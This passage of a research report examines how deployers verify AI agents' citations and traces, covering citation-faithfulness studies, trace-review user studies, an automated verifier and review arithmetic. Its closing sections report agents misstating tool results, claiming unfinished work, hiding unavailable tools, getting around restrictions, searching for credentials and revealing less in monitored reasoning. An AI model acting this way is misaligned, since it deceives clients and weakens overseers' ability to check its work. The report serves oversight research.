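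4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same statement.

| Where the researchers planted the statement | Test cases | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages in the last column cover only the reruns in which the old statement reappeared. These were 63 to 70% of the reruns, because the model worded some answers differently the second time. For random documents, the 12% is 116 of 936. Wallat and colleagues do not give counts for the other two rows, but at the same rates of reappearance, the 57% would be based on roughly 440 to 490 reruns.

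When the model repeated a statement that the researchers had planted in a relevant but uncited document, it cited that document 57% of the time. This is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the figure appears in the paper's abstract as "up to 57% of the citations". Later work, including *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), has repeated the abstract's version.

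A planted fragment led to a citation far more often when the rest of the document was on the topic (57% versus 12%), which also suggests that the model does more than match words.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence in the documents it received, and added a control that used the same documents without the planted words. Subtracting the control's citation rate leaves the rate of citations that the planting caused.

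In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

Their main measure uses passages that the model had received but not cited:

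| Dataset | Source of the passages | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate for this measure was zero on all four datasets. The design implies this result, because without the planted words the model gets its original input and, under the settings used, returns its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

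The control matters more when the planted passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited such a passage anywhere in its answer in 79 to 90% of reruns, but it also did so in 100% of control runs. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim lowers the rerun figure to 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues matched citations to statements, so the counting method doesn't by itself explain their 55%, but they had no control to compare it with.

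Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID. The rate for QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven, and the three datasets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. These rates are far below 57%, but the difference can't be attributed to the control, because the model, the planted text and the counting rule also differ. Khan and Bhuyan scored every rerun, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. Those words appeared in 60 to 74% of answers even when they hadn't been planted.

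They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, were not detectably better or worse than the original model. The third, R-Search, was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The lack of improvement is reasonable to expect, because the reward compares the answer with a reference and ignores which passage the agent cites. However, the agents could not run their own searches in the test, so they may cite differently in the setting they were trained for.

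Khan and Bhuyan concede that a moved citation might count as following instructions, since the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the altered passage now contains some of the claim's words. They did not check a sample of cases by hand. The test shows that word matching can redirect a citation, but it does not establish that the model answered from memory, because the answer may well have come from the passage it cited first.

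### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

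Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. An early part of the model detects that "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question, and later parts build on that match. Swapping the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

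Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the relevant components by 20%. The model then supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed about as accurate. They conclude that citing may run in parallel to answering. This fits the cartoon example, where a few matching words moved the citation without changing the answer. But they studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it forms its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than the results suggest.

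### Changing or deleting the source

A deployer that has kept the source texts can test the answer directly. Suppose the procurement agent reports that contract 4 requires 60 days' notice to cancel. The deployer makes one copy of the contract in which the notice period is 75 days and another without the notice clause. It then restarts the agent from the logged step just before the read, ten times with each version. These results are constructed:

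| Version of contract 4 | Agent reports 60 days | Agent reports 75 days | Another figure or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 changed to 75 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Notice clause deleted | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Rerunning the unchanged version measures random variation. One rerun in ten lost the figure without any edit, so a single changed answer after an edit would prove little. Harmless edits can also affect an answer. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent responded correctly to 92% of edits that kept the meaning of its evidence, but to only 69% of edits that changed it.

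The seven answers of 75 days are the most informative. The model is unlikely to have arrived at that number without the file, so the file determined the answer in those reruns. The two answers of 60 days are ambiguous. The model may have relied on memory, guessed at standard terms, or found the old figure elsewhere, such as in an email.

The 75-day version shows that the contract mattered, although the last row alone could suggest that it hardly did, since six of ten answers stayed the same without the clause. The agent mostly follows the clause when it is there and often falls back on a common notice period when it is missing. Ten reruns are also too few to interpret the drop from nine to six, because a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time even if deleting the clause had no effect.

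These reruns show how the agent tends to behave, but they can't establish whether the run the client relied on was one of the seven or one of the two.

### What models do when a source contradicts their memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, made this kind of substitution on a large scale. They gave six open models 800 questions each, with five passages per question, and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

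Among Qwen models, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. These rates exclude the 19 to 24% of cases in which the model gave neither number. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used its sources.

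Prior knowledge made the model much more likely to keep the original number. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number for 220 claims. After the edit, it still gave that number for 13.2% of them, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims where it had not known the number. However, it followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 claims it knew. Claims about a private supplier contract are presumably more like the second group, although a model can still guess the contract's standard terms.

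The rate also depends on how far the false number is from the true one. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. Models seem more likely to reject an implausible source, so changing 60 days to 75 is a different test from changing it to 600. More usefully, in about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's number and the one it remembered, and objected that the source looked wrong.

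An edit can ruin the test if it leaves clues to the original content. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles of passages unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the rate at which models appeared to answer from memory. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an agent that detected a swap in its data from a file name left in a compressed file's header. A contract repository contains many similar clues, including summaries, file names and older drafts.

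Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish claims made from memory from the others. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a post-rationalizing model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That doesn't quite fit their own test, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage, so a better checker should have noticed that the passages did not support the claims made from memory. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that such checkers also disagree with one another. In ordinary use, however, the passage usually agrees with what the model remembers, and then even a perfect support check cannot show which of the two produced the claim.

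### Deleting documents from an agent's run

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested how deleting a document affects an agent that searches in several steps. Their agent answered questions using up to four searches of Wikipedia. They removed the documents it had read one at a time, and replayed the run from the step where each had appeared, keeping everything before that step as logged. Across 23,322 deletions, the median effect on the answer, the next search and the number of steps was zero.

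Part of the reason is that some passages repeat information the agent already has. In one example, the agent had to name the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It learned early on that Linda Lingle was a Republican, so deleting a later passage that also contained the answer changed nothing. A zero effect therefore doesn't mean that a document was irrelevant or that a citation to it would be wrong.

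Other documents help the agent without containing the answer. A passage that named Lingle as the sixth governor did not mention her party, but it gave the agent the name to search for next. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence and estimate that they make up 36% of those the agent read. The estimate may be too high because it includes any document whose removal made the run worse on balance. Answers were slightly better on average after a deletion, so some runs may have become worse only because the agent happened to take another path.

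For bridge documents, the log itself can contain evidence of use. If a name first appears in a search result and then in the agent's next query, the result probably influenced the query, unless the model already knew the name. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This kind of evidence isn't available for the final answer, because no query follows it.

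### Where errors enter in deep-research systems

Deep-research systems divide the work of writing a cited report among several agents. Searchers fetch and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. The orchestrator may never see the original pages, so a claim can lose its source at any handover.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, use the trace to find where this happens. For each sentence in the report that lacks adequate citations, they start with the agent that wrote it and compare the sentence only with what that agent received:

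1. If the agent's inputs do not support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. If they support it only with the help of material that had no citation, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If the inputs had citations but the sentence has none, the error is an uncited output. If the sentence has some but not enough of them, its citations are insufficient.
4. If the agent made no error, the method moves back to the agent that produced the supporting input and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

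They applied this to reports on 20 research questions from each of three open systems:

| System | Sentences with adequate citations, of those needing them | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit's orchestrator is a much smaller model than those of the other two systems. It often invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them.

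In AI-Q, the method attributes 84.7% of the faulty claims in the final report to the orchestrator, although the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences and the researchers made mistakes in 71% of theirs. This is partly because many of the researchers' notes never reach the report. The method also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, so when a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, it blames only the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of faulty claims that last went wrong at the orchestrator, and some of them may have been wrong earlier.

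A language model makes the judgements in each step. It chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences. It also selects the supporting passages, which determine where the method looks next, and its selections matched the annotators' for 75% of the relevant sentences. This agreement is high enough to find a system's weak points, but not to identify the source of an error in a single sentence.

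Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the other was to give it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be quite different.

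This method needs a log that keeps the full text each agent received and wrote. It tests only whether the inputs support a sentence and whether the citations were passed on, so a sentence the orchestrator wrote from memory could still pass every step.

### When a supporting source is enough

A client who wants to know whether contract 4 renews might reasonably not care whether the model used clause 14.2, because the clause answers the question either way. Abbas and colleagues object that a passage which did not produce a claim is "evidence lacking confirmatory power". That is too strong for a signed contract. If the document is authoritative and current, the client can prove the claim by reading the clause, regardless of how the model produced the answer. The same holds for a quotation, a published price or the text of a law.

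The reply is weaker when the source is not decisive. Suppose the agent predicts that a supplier will raise its prices and cites one of five articles it read. If the model had formed that prediction before reading them, it could have picked the one article that supported it. The log lists the other four, so the client can read those too.

Checking citations is also weaker evidence when the client checks only some of them. A client who opens 20 out of 500 and finds them all correct may still be wrong to trust the rest. If the model guessed that the contracts had standard terms, the guess could be right for 20 ordinary contracts, and the check would reveal nothing about the unusual ones. The check also wouldn't show whether the agent will notice when a supplier changes its terms next year. A claim such as "No other contract renews" also depends on whether the agent took all the text into account.

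Some claims are about what caused an agent's output. A lender may promise that its agent bases each decision only on the applicant's file, or a firm may promise that its agent ignored a confidential document it had opened by mistake. A correct citation doesn't support either promise. Someone investigating a wrong answer also needs to know the cause, because correcting the cited document won't help if another one misled the agent. The deployer has to run substitution tests on its own documents, with enough unchanged reruns to measure random variation. It can then report how often its agent follows a changed source, but not whether the agent used a source in a particular client's run.

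## Studies of people and models reviewing traces

A deployer that shows clients citations or step histories leaves some of the checking to them, and an auditor can give that checking to another model. User studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such displays can make people more trusting or faster, but there is little sign that they help people catch more wrong answers. Models reviewing traces do very well when researchers plant an error and tell them what to look for, and considerably worse otherwise.

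### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. These were either valid, found by a web search on the finished answer, or random, taken from other participants' questions. Wallat and colleagues would class even the valid citations as unfaithful by design, because the software added them after the answer was written.

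Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. In a regression that allowed for differences between participants, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The standard errors were around 0.09, so the gain from random citations could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract reports that they also increased trust.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, which revealed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%, and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never did it. An address alone doesn't show whether the page supports the answer, so checks of the page itself were presumably rarer. People who checked more gave lower ratings, but the study can't show whether doubt led them to check or checking made them doubt. It also didn't measure whether the answers were right,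 so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

Clients with money at stake may be more careful than paid participants who can ask whatever they like. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users, people often verified outputs that mattered to them but typically accepted everyday ones without checking.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) built a display that splits an answer about scientific papers into claims and matches them with claims in the papers. It also lists, in red, relevant claims that the answer left out. Users trusted the answers less with this display, but their confidence and their reliance on the answers did not change significantly.

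### People checking an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

Participants in the initial study ran tasks themselves and could step in at any time. Even so, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In one, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two. In six attempts, the agent could not find an aquarium's youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

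The next study compared three summaries of a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. The study used different tasks for each summary, which may explain part of the gap. The reasons participants gave are more informative than these scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, such as "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly, and the flowchart drew attention to the plan.

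In the final study, each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four and, for the other four, a new interface that linked a checklist to highlighted passages in the trace. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, but the averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace.

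The new interface cut the average time to correctly catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds. But when people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace. This difference is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks caused the higher confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a tick, which repeated the agent's claim in a more convincing form.

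Logs are also hard to review because they are long. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web-agent runs and found that a reader needed only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in an average run to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and abandoned searches. Their tool uses a model to pick out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms in place.

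Fourteen people each reviewed eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with ordinary source links, and had to accept or correct each one. The full trace was available throughout. Correctly completed tasks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with source links. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% with source links, a difference that could easily be chance.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
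|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Trace with linked checklist | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Source links and trace (Zhang and colleagues) | 17 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| HANSEL and trace | 19 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

Across both studies, people caught 60% of the wrong answers and rejected 6% of the right ones. The HANSEL study counted someone who noticed an error but submitted another wrong answer as having missed it, so 60% may be slightly low. But clients would probably do worse than the participants, who knew they were there to check, had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from better displays.

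People's opinions of a display are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. HANSEL's users rated it much better than the links for spotting problems (4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6), even though its gain in accuracy was uncertain. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants judged that the supporting passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, but the study measured usefulness by ratings, not by the errors people caught.

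### How a model can review a trace

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, a system in which models and ordinary code judge a finished run. Sauron receives the user's request, the agent's final response, the trace, the final state of the files and data, and a list of criteria. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that the report is updated, after 51 recorded events. One of the 30 criteria is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. Sauron then works as follows:

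1. A small model groups criteria that need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. The summary guides the search but cannot serve as evidence.
2. A larger model, the investigator, searches the trace and the final state with queries that return limited amounts of text. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that a tool had returned.
3. The investigator proposes findings. Each one needs a type, such as "event order", and a locator that identifies the event, file or stored value it rests on.
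4. A program fetches the content at the locator. It rejects a finding that the agent emailed the report, because it can't retrieve the cited source.
5. If the type allows, the program checks the finding mechanically. It can test whether a named call is present in the cited events or absent from all recorded calls, which of two events came earlier, and whether a stored value equals the claimed one.
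6. Other findings go to a faithfulness checker, a separate model call that sees only the finding and the cited content. It decides whether the content fully supports the finding, without the investigator's reasoning to sway it.
7. The investigator proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet" for each criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified findings support it. If a criterion contains a word like "every", the evidence for "met" has to cover the whole set.
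8. Sauron saves the verdict with its findings and locators, so that a person can follow them back to the source.

The log entry for the truncated read would be enough to judge the criterion "the agent read all 12 contracts in full" unmet. Unlike Zhao's decision rule, Sauron has no "undecidable" verdict. If the investigator runs out of time or queries, the criterion counts as unmet, with a marker for missing evidence. Anyone who counts the verdicts without reading the markers will therefore count unsettled cases as failures.

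### How well Sauron did

The main test used 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had labelled 2,586 criteria. Sanayei and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Sauron scored 0.96 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main model. Gandalf, the strongest competitor, scored 0.92 without seeing the trace. The gap was wider on the 411 criteria about how the agent worked (0.97 to 0.90).

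Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. All but three of these differences were over how to read the criterion. For example, Sauron failed a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the criterion included the year.

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing all checks on the investigator's findings lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Removing just the mechanical checks made no difference, because the faithfulness checker handled those findings equally well. Most of the accuracy therefore came from consulting the trace. The mechanical checks may still be worth keeping where an agent might write text meant to sway a reviewer, since Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text can mislead model-based checks.

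Another test used 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty version and one clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Autorubric, a simpler model judge that received the full trace, caught 84% with 13% false alarms. These figures overstate how well all the systems would work for an auditor who doesn't know what went wrong, because each test used a single criterion written to target the fault.

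Sauron's verdicts also depend on the harness logging every call. For one type of planted fault, Sanayei and colleagues deleted a successful call from a trace and counted "unmet" as the right answer to whether the call had succeeded. If a harness dropped the entry by mistake, as SWE-agent sometimes does, Sauron would still answer "unmet", even though the agent had done the work.

### Errors that nobody planted

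TRAIL, a benchmark from 2025, comes closer to an audit. It contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 real errors of 21 types. A system has to say which types occur and where. Sanayei and colleagues report these scores, all with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | Sauron, general tasks | TRAIL's own judge, general tasks | Sauron, coding tasks | TRAIL's own judge, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of error present (F1) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
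| Marked locations found | 73% | 55% | 43% | 21% |
| Location and type both right | 44% | 22% | 10% | 4% |

Sauron is clearly better than the older judge, but its results are far below the 97% for planted faults. On coding tasks, it matched both the place and the type of an error only one time in ten. The scores in the two lower rows also don't account for false alarms, so a system could raise them by flagging more places. The data may explain part of the shortfall, since TRAIL supplies no final state to compare with the trace and its error types are open to dispute.

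The task in Who&When, also from 2025, is to identify the decisive step in a failed run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the step a human annotator picks often comes after the point where a wrong belief first entered a plan or list of facts. A model that finds the earlier point would lose marks despite giving a more useful diagnosis. In almost half the runs in one part of a benchmark, the harness, not an agent, produced the final answer. A method could therefore score well by blaming an agent for a model provider's error message.

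The same study offers the best reason to keep reviewing traces. In 72% of failed runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who noticed these contradictions could catch many failures. But the figures cover only failed runs, and successful runs may also contain many harmless contradictions that would cause false alarms.

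Reviewing software also tends to do worse on tests its makers didn't design. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) re-check the results of agent tests from archived evidence. When they corrupted that evidence, their system accepted none of the 26 corrupted episodes inspired by its own rules, but it caught only 25 of 39 in an externally generated set. The added complexity was still worthwhile, because simple log checks caught only 4 of those 39.

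### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a deployer has 10,000 runs, and 2% of them contain an error that matters. That makes 200 faulty runs and 9,800 sound ones. The share of flags that are real depends on the error rate *p*, the reviewer's detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

`share of flags that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)`

The table assumes that the person performs like the participants above, with 60% detection and 6% false alarms, and that the model has Sauron's rates for planted faults. In the last row, the person reviews only what the model flagged and judges it independently.

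| Reviewer | Real errors flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 120 | 588 | 17% | 80 |
| Model | 194 | 196 | 50% | 6 |
| Model, then person | 116 | 12 | 91% | 84 |

Most of the person's flags are false, even though the person correctly passes 94% of sound runs, because there are 49 sound runs for every faulty one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of runs that are faulty, which is 2% here. If the model's false-alarm rate rose to 10% on real work, only 17% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate of Maxwell's receipt checker rose by more than that when the checker moved from a benchmark to live runs.

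Having a person review the model's flags removes nearly all the false ones but also discards 78 errors that the model had caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missed error harms the client. A deployer could instead have the person spend longer on each flag, since there are only 390.

These calculations treat each run as one yes-or-no question, but a full checklist has many. In its main test, Sauron wrongly failed 44 criteria across 100 runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 4,400 false flags. Over three-quarters of the errors came from reading criteria too strictly, so clearer wording would help.

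### Sampling and workload

Grunde-McLaughlin's participants took an average of 221 seconds per answer with the new interface. At that speed, a person would need about 615 hours to review all 10,000 runs, but only 24 hours to review the 390 that the model flagged. Sauron cost roughly $3 per run in its main test, or $30,000 for 10,000 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna it cost about 8 cents per run, and F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.91. Neither price includes writing the criteria, about 26 per run, which was largely human work. A deployer whose agent repeats one kind of task could reuse the criteria.

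*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of doing a full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as the task went on. A constant 60% detection rate is therefore an optimistic assumption for someone reviewing their fortieth trace of the day.

A random sample can estimate the error rate, but it is a poor way to find individual errors. If 2% of runs are faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of them, a review of 100 runs has a 30% chance of finding nothing. If the same reviewer raises no false alarms and finds no faults in about 250 runs, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. But if 200 of 10,000 runs are faulty, a sample of 250 will include only five of them on average, and clients who relied on the other 195 will not learn from the review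 that those runs were faulty.

The usual approach is to review the runs with the highest stakes or the most suspicious traces. This finds more errors per hour, but it can't reveal the overall error rate or the errors that the selection method misses. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer chose 90 traces partly using automatic flags, so the paper limits its agreement figures to those traces. A deployer can find errors efficiently and still estimate the overall error rate by reviewing every flagged run and a random sample of the runs that the model passed.

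### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's judgement without checking it properly. The 91% in the table is based on the assumption that the person ignores the model's output. If the person confirms every flag, half of the flags are still false, but the deployer can claim that a human reviewed them.

Something like this may have happened with those 90 traces. The reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 traces, confirmed all the labels at once instead of answering each question separately. These confirmations are weak evidence that the labels were accurate, but they don't prove bias, because the labels may well have been right.

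Hiding the labels from annotators removes the model's influence, but it doesn't make a vague question clearer. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* also reports a test in which two annotators labeled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels. Their agreement on whether the agent had verified its own work was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Did the agent open page 41 of contract 7?" would probably produce better agreement than "Did the agent check its work?"

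Another reply is that people rely too much on a system when checking takes more effort than it seems worth. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites research in which overreliance fell once explanations made checking easier. HANSEL made checking easier, but it also made people depend on its model's choice of pages. In 54 of 56 trials, participants went straight from the answer to the pages the model had selected, and in a separate test the model missed about 14% of the pages a reader needed. Someone who checks only the selected pages may miss one that contradicts the answer.

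To help with this problem, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies wanted to see what the agent had looked for and not found, which sources it had skipped, and what it had assumed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own verdict before showing the system's.

Deployers can measure how much these remedies help. Zhao proposed planting known violations to test auditors, and a deployer could likewise add known errors to its reviewers' ordinary queue. It could then record the share they catch with and without the model's verdict on the screen, which would replace the assumed 60% with a measured figure and show how far the reviewers follow the model.

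## Observations of deployed agents and of what companies log

The review calculation assumed that 2% of an agent's runs contain an error that matters. Measured rates of misreporting vary widely. In March 2026, ChatGPT misstated or invented a tool's result in about 0.2% of its turns, according to OpenAI's graders. In one of OpenAI's tests, a later model whose search tool was unavailable failed to disclose this 78% of the time. The first figure comes from ordinary traffic and the second from tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke the failure, so the two are compatible.

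Nearly all of these figures come from the laboratories that built the models, and none describes an agent that another company runs for its own clients.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

The most recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a model released in September. Before the release, OpenAI estimated how Astra would behave as a coding agent by replaying work that its own employees had done with Codex:

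1. OpenAI took past tasks that involved at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could restore.
2. It kept each conversation up to the agent's final turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn.
3. Another model supplied the tool results. To make them realistic, it could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace.
4. A monitoring model read the new turn, including Astra's reasoning, and gave any misbehaviour a category and a severity from 0 to 4.

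OpenAI did the same with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's at severity 1 or 2. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or higher.

Low-severity flags are the relevant ones here because OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples of them. But the totals also include other misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, so 13.6% is not a rate of false reports. OpenAI says flags for deception and concealed uncertainty became less common with Astra, while flags for searching for credentials became more common.

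As of April 2026, an exaggerated report was unlikely to reach a human reviewer at OpenAI. The company's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that staff mainly reviewed transcripts of severity 3 and 4, although OpenAI was developing ways to escalate unusual cases of lower severity. The card also reports a similar replay in which GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though it had done work that already existed. A complete log should expose such a claim because it would contain no edits by the agent to the relevant files.

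The replays were fairly realistic. When a judge model saw an original run next to Astra's simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. Suspecting a test could have made Astra behave better, but its advantage over Sol on severe flags was slightly larger in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

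A more serious problem is that some of the drop in flags could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the model's reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information there. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the drop this could explain.

### Ordinary ChatGPT traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured misbehaviour in about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with GPT-5.2. For each kind of misbehaviour, a GPT-5 grader labelled the last turn of a conversation. For the kinds below, the grader could also read the model's reasoning.

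| What the grader looked for | GPT-5.4, March 2026 (per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 to January 2026 (per 100,000 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated a tool's output or invented a result | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Claimed to have completed the task or answered the question without doing so | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Used the browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had searched | 35.2 | 11.0 |
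| Claimed to be working in the background | 8.3 | 16.0 |

One turn can appear in several rows, so the share of GPT-5.4's turns that contain at least one of these false reports is between 0.26%, if the rows overlap completely, and about 0.51%, if they never overlap. The rate among turns that used a tool is presumably higher, because many ChatGPT turns need no tools.

False statements about tools became three times as common from one model to the next. A change in what people asked for probably doesn't explain this, because when Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns, close to the 206.8 they later measured. But rates also changed from week to week while the model stayed the same, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt during these periods. Deployers can't assume that a newer model reports its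 work more honestly.

Even at the higher rate, having people read runs to find false statements would be inefficient. If 0.2% of runs contain a false statement about a tool, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 6% of sound runs, like the participants in the user studies, would raise about 50 false flags for every correct one. A program that compares claims with tool calls is better suited to this kind of error, provided its false-alarm rate is very low.

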